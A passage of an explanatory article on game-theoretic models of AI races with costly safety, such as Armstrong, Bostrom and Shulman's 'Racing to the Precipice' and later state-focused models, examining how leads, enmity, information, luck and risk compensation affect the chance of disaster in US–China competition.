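# Race models with costly safety, applied to rival states instead of firms

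## Why safety can cost a race, and what differs when the racers are states

A developer that has nearly finished a powerful AI system can spend six more months testing it, which lowers the chance of an accident but gives a rival time to finish first. Costly-safety race models formalize this tradeoff. In these models, effort or time that a player spends on safety lowers its chance of winning, so each player has a reason to cut safety even if all of them would prefer a careful race. Most of these models describe firms or unnamed "teams", but officials and commentators now apply the same reasoning to states, above all the United States and China. States differ from firms in ways that could change the result. A state cannot close down and go into another business, and it may fear far worse from losing than a fall in profits.

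The premise that safety slows development is plausible but thinly supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and cites an unpublished 2022 paper. In a real case from November 2026, the American company Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next large model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, while smaller research projects continued and made up part of the lost time.

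Safety delayed one firm by some weeks, but whether such a delay worsens a racer's position depends on the rival. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that conclusion. It estimates that Chinese developers trail by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow American work closely. On that view, an American delay also slows Chinese developers, because they have fewer new models to learn from.

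In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of frontier AI, and met the objection that a foreign rival would carry on. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some Chinese statements fit the objection. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

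### What a race model contains

Nearly every costly-safety race model has players, a prize for whoever finishes first, a choice of how much speed to give up for safety, and a chance of disaster that rises as safety falls. In a small invented example, two equally able developers each choose to test or to rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it finishes first. A tested system is always safe, while a rushed system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that ruins both developers. Winning safely is worth 50 to a developer, a safe win by the rival is worth 10, and a disaster is worth 0.

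If both test, each has an expected payoff of 30, the average of 50 and 10. If the developer rushes and the rival tests, the developer gets four-fifths of 50, or 40, and the rival gets four-fifths of 10, or 8. If both rush, each gets four-fifths of 30, or 24. The table lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 30, 30 | 8, 40 |
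| **Developer rushes** | 40, 8 | 24, 24 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which rushing is best for each player whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual testing to mutual rushing. If the rival tests, rushing yields 40 and testing yields 30; if the rival rushes, rushing yields 24 and testing yields 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires only that four payoffs descend in this order: the temptation to rush alone (40), the reward for mutual testing (30), the punishment for mutual rushing (24), and the "sucker" payoff for testing against a rival that rushes (8).

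Both developers rushing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. If one switched to testing while the other rushed, its payoff would fall from 24 to 8. Both testing is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 30 to 40 by rushing. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and it is not quite a forecast either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, without claiming to know what the other player will do.

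Now suppose that a rushed system causes a disaster half the time instead of a fifth of the time, and leave everything else alone.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 30, 30 | 5, 25 |
| **Developer rushes** | 25, 5 | 15, 15 |

The game is now a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to test if the other tests and to rush if the other rushes. Some authors call it a trust dilemma. The older name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau, who described two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Mutual testing and mutual rushing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual testing.

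The developers can still end up racing. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to test or rush expects a payoff of 20 from rushing and 17.5 from testing, so it rushes. Testing has the higher expected payoff only if the developer thinks the chance that its rival will test is above two-thirds.

The switch between the two games comes at a disaster risk of 40%. Below that level, a developer gains by rushing even when it knows that its rival is testing. The exact figure depends on the invented payoffs, but the pattern worries writers on AI races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* includes a warning that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. In both tables, rushing is also the best reply to rushing. Testing alone does not protect a developer here, because the rival finishes first and its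 accident ruins both.

### Which game states are playing

Much of the argument about AI and national rivalry is over whether the payoffs are those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two governments would have no reason to race if each could convince the other that it would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still want to race, so an agreement would also need penalties or some other change to the payoffs.

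*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between states, then rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest once its dangers are counted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more formal version of the dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number that represents the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone loses security by this measure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. This result depends largely on the formula having no term for accidents, which leaves the danger of racing out of the calculation.

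Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing and pausing in the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. The model allows the cost of losing control of the AI to exceed the value of winning, and the kind of game the states face depends on how high they think that cost is. If they think it is low, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. At some higher values the game becomes one of trust, and at still higher values both states pause. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are a way to sort scenarios and are not evidence about governments.

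A race may not be a dilemma at all until the risk of accidents is counted. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, because mutual racing leaves both players better off than mutual safety would. Over the whole race, each player expects 59 if both always play safe, and 68 multiplied by its chance of avoiding an accident if both always play unsafe. Mutual safety is therefore better for both only if the accident risk exceeds about 13%.

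### Where the models come from

The finish line in these models comes from the economics of patents. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses how firms compete when the first inventor earns a large premium. A small difference in timing then makes a large difference in payoff, which turns competition into a race.

The model's central result is that a firm that starts behind, however slightly, drops out at the beginning unless it has some prospect of jumping ahead. Research costs money from the first day, while a firm's chance of discovery grows with experience, so early work runs at an expected loss. One firm alone would profit in the end, but two firms that both stayed until the discovery would both lose money. The firm with the head start is the first to reach the point at which carrying on pays. Its rival would have to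 give up then, and because it can foresee this, it quits at the start. A firm that is behind might be able to jump ahead if, for example, research proceeds in stages or each firm sees the other's progress with a delay.

Letting players opt out also changes the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player may opt out for a payoff between those for mutual rushing and mutual restraint. If opting out were worth 27 in the first table above, a developer whose rival rushed would prefer it to the 24 from rushing, and mutual rushing would no longer be an equilibrium.

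Models of hostile states developed separately. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith 2020) describes two influential ways of modelling arms races. One is a pair of equations by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson for the arms of two countries, x and y. The first equation is dx/dt = ky − ax + g. Country A arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and slower the more its own arms burden it (−ax), while its grievances add a constant push (g). The equations don't model choices; Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

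The other approach treats arming as a prisoner's dilemma. Arms-race models describe states, but they usually have no winner. Smith notes that arms races lack the clear start and finish lines of athletic races.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman combined a finish line and enmity between the players in a model of AI development, and added a disaster that becomes more likely as the winner cuts safety. They don't specify who the competing "teams" are, though at one point they recommend building trust "between nations and groups".

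Later authors have filled the gap in different ways. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that face a common disaster, and remark in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model states from the start, as does Gan (2026), whose *Agreements Have a Clock* models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. Replacing firms with states requires no new mathematics, but whether the assumptions suit states is a much harder question.

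A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but it is not evidence that they hold. For example, Richardson took the growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his equations, but Smith points out that each country's domestic arms industry could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival.

People who model AI races have less evidence to work from, because nobody has yet finished such a race, so they have to choose the numbers themselves. Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe for a racing state at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. Gan states that his baseline figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk.

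### Six assumptions that matter when the players are states

Race models make different choices on each of these points, and a choice that is reasonable for firms may be wrong for governments.

- Exit means leaving the competition for good at a bearable loss, as a firm does when it closes, merges or changes its business, and a state has no obvious equivalent.
- The cost of losing for a firm is mostly money, while a defeated state may face coercion, war or subjugation.
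- Accidents may harm every player, as in the two tables above, or only the player that caused them, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where an accident in a race between companies wipes out the unsafe company's own payoff and nobody else's.
- Selection drives the models in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones disappear, and it works differently on states because so few of them die.
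- Repetition gives players a chance to reward restraint and punish cheating, which a single decisive race does not, and rivalry between states can last for generations.
- A single decision-maker with one set of preferences stands for each player in most models, although a state is made up of many actors and must also govern the firms that build its AI.

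## The basic model: how a capability lead buys safety

Many later models of AI races extend or challenge *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong and colleagues reduce the race to a single choice of safety level for each player. When two players know each other's strength, the leader can maintain safety in proportion to its lead, but a given lead allows less safety the more the laggard dreads losing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its size.

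### Scores, payoffs and the unit of safety

Each player has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each player also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A player's score is c − s, and the player with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect on the risk, because only the winner's system runs.

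A player gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a player does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for the player as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

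The score is capability minus safety, so both are measured in the same unit. Going from no safety to total safety lowers the score by exactly as much as losing 1 unit of capability. The model doesn't include time, but months can illustrate the scale. If total safety would delay a project by a year, a leader that is six months ahead has a capability lead, Δ, of 0.5.

Each cut in safety makes a player more likely to win but makes the win less valuable. A winner with s = 0 is certain to cause a disaster, so players don't drop all precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a team with no precautions would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something more valuable.

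### How far the leader has to cut

Take two players who know each other's capability, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s. The laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's safe win multiplied by the chance that the win is safe. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader as long as

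s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader's safety is above Δ/e, the laggard gains by cutting its own safety and winning. At Δ/e that gain disappears. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it already wins at Δ/e and would only make its own system more dangerous. It therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report.

The laggard's safety settles at 1 − e times the leader's. The two scores are then equal and the leader wins the tie, but it can't raise its safety any further without losing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies rival states in a version of the model that adds luck, and proves that both players' choices approach these levels as the luck disappears. The proof also singles out this equilibrium from others that exist without luck.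 Those have even lower safety, and in them the laggard has cut safety so far that it would rather lose than win.

Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both players start at total safety. The leader is then set to win, and the laggard expects 0.5 from losing. If the laggard cuts its safety to 0.79, it wins and expects 0.79. The leader can get back in front by cutting its own safety to 0.98. The laggard responds by cutting to 0.77, and the leader cuts again. Each cut raises the expected outcome for the player that makes it.

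The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To win from there, the laggard would need a safety level below 0.2, and losing is worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4). The chance of disaster is then 60%. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it is willing to cut its safety to zero. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

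| Chance of disaster | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **Lead of 0.2** | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| **Lead of 0.5** | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The leader wins in every cell of this table. It would also have won if both players had stayed at total safety, so the race only adds risk. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, mutual total safety would give the leader 1 and the laggard 0.5, while the race gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to stay at total safety. At an enmity of 1, however, the laggard gets nothing with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

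Armstrong and colleagues give every player the same enmity, but the e in the derivation is the laggard's. The leader's own enmity drops out because the leader wins anyway and needs only to keep its rival from undercutting it on safety. If the two players' enmities differed, a leading state's room for safety would depend on how the other state expected to fare if the leader won. The leader could then gain room by making its victory less frightening to its rival, without moving further ahead.

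Bova and colleagues examine one way to make losing less bad for firms, a "windfall clause" in which every firm promises to donate part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose two players with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 each pledge half of the prize, and both consider a prize spent on those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, even though it gives away half the prize if it wins, and the laggard's rises from 0.20 to 0.35. But the promise has to hold after the race is over. Bova and colleagues concede that a winning firm might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and it would be even harder to hold a victorious state to its promise.

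Limited behavioural evidence suggests that falling behind makes players less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which cannot happen in a model where everyone chooses once. The experiment is consistent with the direction of the result but can't test the formula.

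### What raises the average risk

So far the lead has been a given number. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average chance of disaster before anyone's capability is drawn, when the lead is still unknown. They do this for three cases: no player knows any capability, each player knows only its own, or every player knows all capabilities. Their formulas give these averages when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

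| Average chance of disaster | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| **No one knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each player knows its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone knows everything** | 42% | 67% |

More players usually mean more danger, but the reason depends on what the players know about capabilities. When nobody knows any capability, each of n players has a 1/n chance of winning. A player suffers from its own cut in safety only if it wins, so the cut puts it at risk one time in five with five players, instead of one time in two with two. A small cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both cases, so players have more reason to cut safety as the field grows. When everyone knows every capability, more players increase the danger because leads are smaller. The average gap between the best two players is μ/(n + 1), which here falls from 0.67 with two players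 to 0.33 with five.

When each player knows only its own capability, adding players can make the race safer, because weak players take the risks and a weak player is less likely to win against more rivals. This happens only if capability matters a great deal (a high μ). At enmity of 0.5, going from two players to five raises the average risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5.

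The maximum capability μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If μ is 0.5, the gap between the strongest possible player and the weakest is half of what a player can gain by abandoning safety. If μ is 10, abandoning safety will rarely change who wins. With two players, enmity of 1 and full information, the average risk is 83% at μ = 0.5, 42% at μ = 2 and about 10% at μ = 10. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

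Governments have little control over μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of players. States rarely merge, so the nearest equivalent would be a joint project, which the paper also lists as a way to lower enmity.

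### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The paper's best-known claim is that information raises the risk. In the table above, the risk rises from zero when the two players know nothing to 42% when they know everything.

A player that knows nothing has no reason to think that it is weak or that its rival is close. It weighs a modest gain in its chance of winning against a downside that it will bear half the time. With these numbers, it chooses total safety.

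Once each player learns its own capability, a weak player has almost no reason not to cut safety, because it will probably lose the race and its own cuts hurt it only if it wins. Slightly stronger players then have to cut safety as well to stay ahead of the weak ones. With two players, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so safety rises with capability. Most of the danger comes from races where every player turns out to be weak.

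If all capabilities are public, strong players can be dangerous too. Two very capable players that are almost equal will both cut safety deeply, because each can see that a small cut could decide the race. As μ rises, the chance of a close race falls, but more slowly than the chance that both players are weak. Public information is therefore the most dangerous of the three situations when capability matters a lot.

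The abstract states the result more broadly than the formulas allow. Risk is never higher when players know nothing about capabilities than when they have private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With two players, enmity of 0.2 and μ of 0.5, the average risk is 72% if each player knows only its own capability and 35% if all capabilities are public. At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.2 is enough for total safety, but the leader has to know about its lead to use it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that enough luck in the race has a similar effect.

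A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, also questions the model's assumption that each developer picks a safety level and keeps to it until the AI is finished. In practice, a developer could become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current work was an existential risk. Learning about one's own progress would then sometimes raise safety, which weakens the claim that such knowledge is harmful. The objection seems to apply mainly to the private-information result and less to the claim about knowing a rival's position.

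It is also unclear which of the three situations the United States and China are in. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the first, because organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. David Sacks's estimate of the American lead implies a situation closer to public information, although a lead in today's models may not be a lead in the technology that decides the race.

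Even if ignorance is safer, governments could not easily act on this. The paper suggests that teams might keep what they know secret when enmity or the weight of capability is high, but warns in a footnote that secrecy hinders the trust an agreement needs. Secrecy would also make it harder for two rival states to check whether the other was keeping to a pause.

### What the model assumes about the players

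In the model, a wider lead makes the leader safer, but leads are assigned at random. The model leaves out the cost of building a lead and how rivals would react to the attempt. It also assumes that the leader can use its lead only for safety, whereas a state might prefer to use it to get further ahead. These simplifications limit how far Δ/e supports the argument that a government should widen its lead.

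The model also assumes that a developer must give up some capability to be safer. *Superintelligence 28* includes comments by Miles Brundage, who thinks the race model in Bostrom's book is probably too simple to fit reality well. He notes that safety and capability may support each other, for example if AI develops through long and frequent interaction with people. In that case, a careful developer gives up less capability than the model assumes, and perhaps none.

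Other assumptions matter more once the players are states. The model has only one race, and each player makes one choice in it, so a leader can't run ahead now and slow down later. Fudenberg and Koh instead let each firm set its speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full sprint.

The model also assumes that the best performer wins with certainty, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. Even a tiny lead then guarantees a win if the laggard does not respond. A tiny cut in safety can also decide the race, which drives safety toward zero when two players are nearly level. If luck played a part, a small cut would improve a player's chance of winning only slightly.

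The basic model assumes that every competitor takes part. Taking part is free, unlike in patent-race models, so a laggard never has a reason to leave, and its presence is enough to make the leader cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out the option of staying out, and note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. The assumption may suit the two strongest rivals in AI better than it suits everyone else.

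The model assumes that a disaster leaves every player with a payoff of zero. Bova and colleagues point out that this need not mean extinction, since a disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology could also wipe out everyone's gains. The derivation relies heavily on this assumption. Because a disaster would hurt the laggard too, it benefits from the leader's precautions and minds losing the race less when the leader is safer. If an accident ruined only the leader, the laggard would not have this reason to prefer a safer leader.

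Finally, the model caps enmity at 1. A player at that limit is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's safe victory. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider players that would prefer the disaster. A government that fears subjugation might come near the limit, though few companies would.

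## Two models written for states: luck in winning and the option to wait

In the basic model, the player with the higher score always wins, and nobody can delay the decision. Two models of races between states relax these assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a weaker state sometimes finishes first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let a state wait until it understands a dangerous technology better. Luck makes states less reckless in close races, and it can make public information useful. When states can wait, safer technology can raise the total risk, and a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie.

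### How luck enters the race

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues keeps the payoffs of the basic model and applies them to two states. A state's performance, k, is its capability (again a random number between 0 and μ) minus its safety level, s. The expected payoff of state i, racing against state j, is

sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − e) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins).

The new part is the chance of winning, which comes from a logistic contest function. This is a formula that turns a difference in performance into a probability:

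Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its performance. A performance advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain and the results match those of the basic model.

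Decisiveness is low when researchers still have to search through many ideas for one that works. It is high when the new technology is the next version of an existing one, because more resources then lead fairly predictably to success. In these terms, David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" is a claim that the AI race is highly decisive. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of function in their model of states, with a measure of technological uncertainty, σ, in place of 1/m.

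If neither state knows any capability, not even its own, both choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (2e × [F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if this is larger than 1.

The term in square brackets, F(μ) − F(0), is the probability that the sum of one state's capability and the luck of the contest lies between 0 and μ. Without luck, the sum always falls in that range, so the term equals 1. More luck spreads the sum more widely, which makes the term smaller and the safety level higher. Dividing the term by μ gives the extra chance of winning that a state gets from each small cut in safety.

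With μ and enmity both at 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster if there is no luck. The chance falls to 42% when m is 10 and 31% when m is 5. When m is 2, both states choose total safety.

### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

Even a small cut in safety can greatly improve a state's chances of winning a decisive race. If luck mostly determines the winner, the same cut helps little, and the state still bears the danger.

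The effect is strongest when two states are equally capable and both know it. In the basic model, they cut safety to zero. When luck also affects who wins, the payoff and contest functions above imply a safety level of 2/(me), again capped at 1. The next table applies the same functions to states that know each other's capability and have an enmity of 0.5.

| Chance of disaster | No luck | m = 10 | m = 5 |
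|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied** | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| **Lead of 0.2** | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| **Lead of 0.5** | 0% | 15% | 5% |

A wider lead still makes the race safer in every column. But luck is harmful in the bottom row. Without luck, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 can choose total safety and still be sure to win. With m at 10, it wins about 84% of the time, and the rest of the time the laggard wins with a safety level of only 0.57. The leader also cuts its own safety slightly, to 0.91, because each cut now improves its chances of winning.

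This is why decisive races are usually, but not always, more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness (unless the risk is already zero) when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the average risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one settled almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, the average risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

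Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify and suggest that states' beliefs about it depend on how quickly and surely they expect research to progress. The paper's example is the wartime bomb project, where estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb once ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Because states choose their level of safety based on these beliefs, exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous. Even a state that thinks luck matters a lot might cut safety if it believed its rival disagreed.

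### When knowing the rival's position helps

Public information has two opposite effects. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut safety hard if they learn that they are nearly level. Decisiveness, m, determines which effect is larger. In simulations with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

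The switch happens because a little luck has more effect on states in a near-tie under public information than on a state that knows only that it is weak. In the near-tie, it removes much of the advantage of a tiny cut in safety, so both states quickly become more careful.

Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private information at any level of decisiveness. The paper concedes that it is the least realistic case, because states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology.

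A model of competing firms also gives some support to openness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace.

The historical support is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap with a capable leader seemed large. They give the missile race of the 1950s as a case of high risk under private information. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The space race is their example of high risk when capabilities are public and close. South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are their examples of low risk. They chose the cases to illustrate the model and did not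 measure how much safety anyone gave up, and a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

### Shared responsibility, enmity and regime type

So far only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. If state i wins, the chance of avoiding disaster becomes γsᵢ + (1 − γ)sⱼ, where γ is the winner's share of responsibility for safety. At γ = 1 the loser's precautions have no effect, and at γ = 0.5 both states' precautions matter equally.

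Sharing responsibility makes both states less careful. Part of the benefit of a state's precautions now goes to its rival if the rival wins, while the state still loses as much performance by taking them. When neither state knows any capability, the safety level from the earlier formula is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ). In the example with μ and enmity at 1 and m at 5, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 halves safety and raises the chance of disaster from 31% to 66%. In the paper's simulations, sharing responsibility also reduces safety when information is public. This version probably suits AI better than the original, because a losing state may test dangerous systems of its own before the race ends.

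Higher enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know about capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons enmity may be high: the states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may give the winner a large advantage. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut safety in a race to build a slightly better fighter jet. Enmity is most harmful in decisive races where both states affect safety, and in those races the risk can come close to its maximum while enmity is still low.

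The extension on regime type assumes that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on how the two treat casualties in war. Under this assumption, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, because the autocracy takes fewer precautions and a democracy that faces it responds by cutting its own. The mathematics applies to any state that cares less about disasters, democratic or not. The model provides no evidence on whether autocracies care less about AI disasters.

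### One period of a race in which states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models the decision of when to use a technology. Its public draft, from November 2022, is labeled "preliminary", while the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues has passed peer review, so the draft's results need more caution. Readers can still check its main example by working through the equations.

Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each chooses one of these actions:

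- Waiting means that the state does not use the technology in this period.
- Partial deployment means using a version one level below the best that the state can build. It is less powerful, but the state understands it better.
- Full deployment means using the most powerful version that the state can build.

A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully, since it has no weaker version to deploy instead. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no chance of failure or disaster.

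Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and ties are broken at random. The other state deploys only if the first deployment fails harmlessly. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of rising one level before the next period begins.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Adding 1 to each payoff gives the basic model's payoffs of 1, 1 − e and 0, so enmity (e) has the same meaning in both models. Stafford and colleagues require e to be below 1, which means that each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

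Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In the draft's main example, a version of level-1 power fails harmlessly half the time, partial deployment has a 5% chance of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to rise a level. Suppose also that full deployment has a 20% chance of disaster.

If the leader deploys partly and the laggard waits, the leader has a 45% chance of winning and there is a 5% chance of disaster. Otherwise the race continues, and the leader may then reach level 3 and win safely, or the laggard may catch up at level 2. If the laggard deploys instead of waiting, it has a 22.5% chance of winning in this period, but the chance of disaster rises to about 19% because the laggard is using a version it barely understands.

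### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Risk compensation means taking greater risks once an activity becomes safer. In this model, making the most powerful technology safer may lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen a weaker one. One state's bolder choice also puts pressure on the other.

The table below uses the same example with enmity at 0.3 and varies only the danger of full deployment. The last column gives the chance that the race ever ends in disaster when the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

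| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | Waits | Waits | Deploy partly | 4% |
| **18%** | Deploys partly | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| **16%** | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| **6%** | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 6% |

When the risk from full deployment is above about 20%, both states wait while one is ahead. The leader is willing to wait because it expects only partial deployment if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, a tie would lead to full deployment, so the leader tries to win earlier with its weaker version. Below about 17%, the laggard is no longer willing to wait, and both states deploy fully.

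Making the most powerful version safer therefore raises the overall risk from 4% to 9%, then to 17%. After that, no one can become any bolder, so further safety improvements lower the risk. But cutting the danger of full deployment from 25% to 6% still leaves the overall risk slightly higher than at the start.

Stafford and colleagues choose the safest equilibrium wherever several exist, so real states could do worse than these figures. They prove the pattern for tied states when partial deployment is safe enough and the weaker version works neither too rarely nor too often. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations.

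More hostile states are less prone to this problem, because they are already using the dangerous versions. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the laggard holds back only when the risk of full deployment exceeds about 30%. Below that level, safety research mostly makes deployments safer. States are most likely to cancel out the benefit of safety research when their rivalry is mild enough that danger still restrains them.

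Two models of competing firms produce a related effect. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race perpetually if risk is low but not if it is high. In the baseline of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops advancing is no longer in danger, and a technology that is more hazardous at every stage always produces a shorter race. But if the danger persists after firms stop, greater hazard makes the race longer, because firms that already face severe risk have less to lose.

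None of this shows how strong risk compensation would be in AI. The forum post *notes on risk compensation* is meant to present the logic, without arguing that it applies in any particular field. The sudden jumps in the table also depend on the small number of versions that states can choose from. With many versions, behaviour would probably change more gradually.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they can make powerful weapons much safer. That would require knowing how close a government was to deploying, which outsiders could rarely judge. Their other suggestion, which depends less on such knowledge, is that researchers make a weaker version of the technology safer, giving states a reason to choose it over the stronger one.

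### When a laggard is more dangerous than a tie

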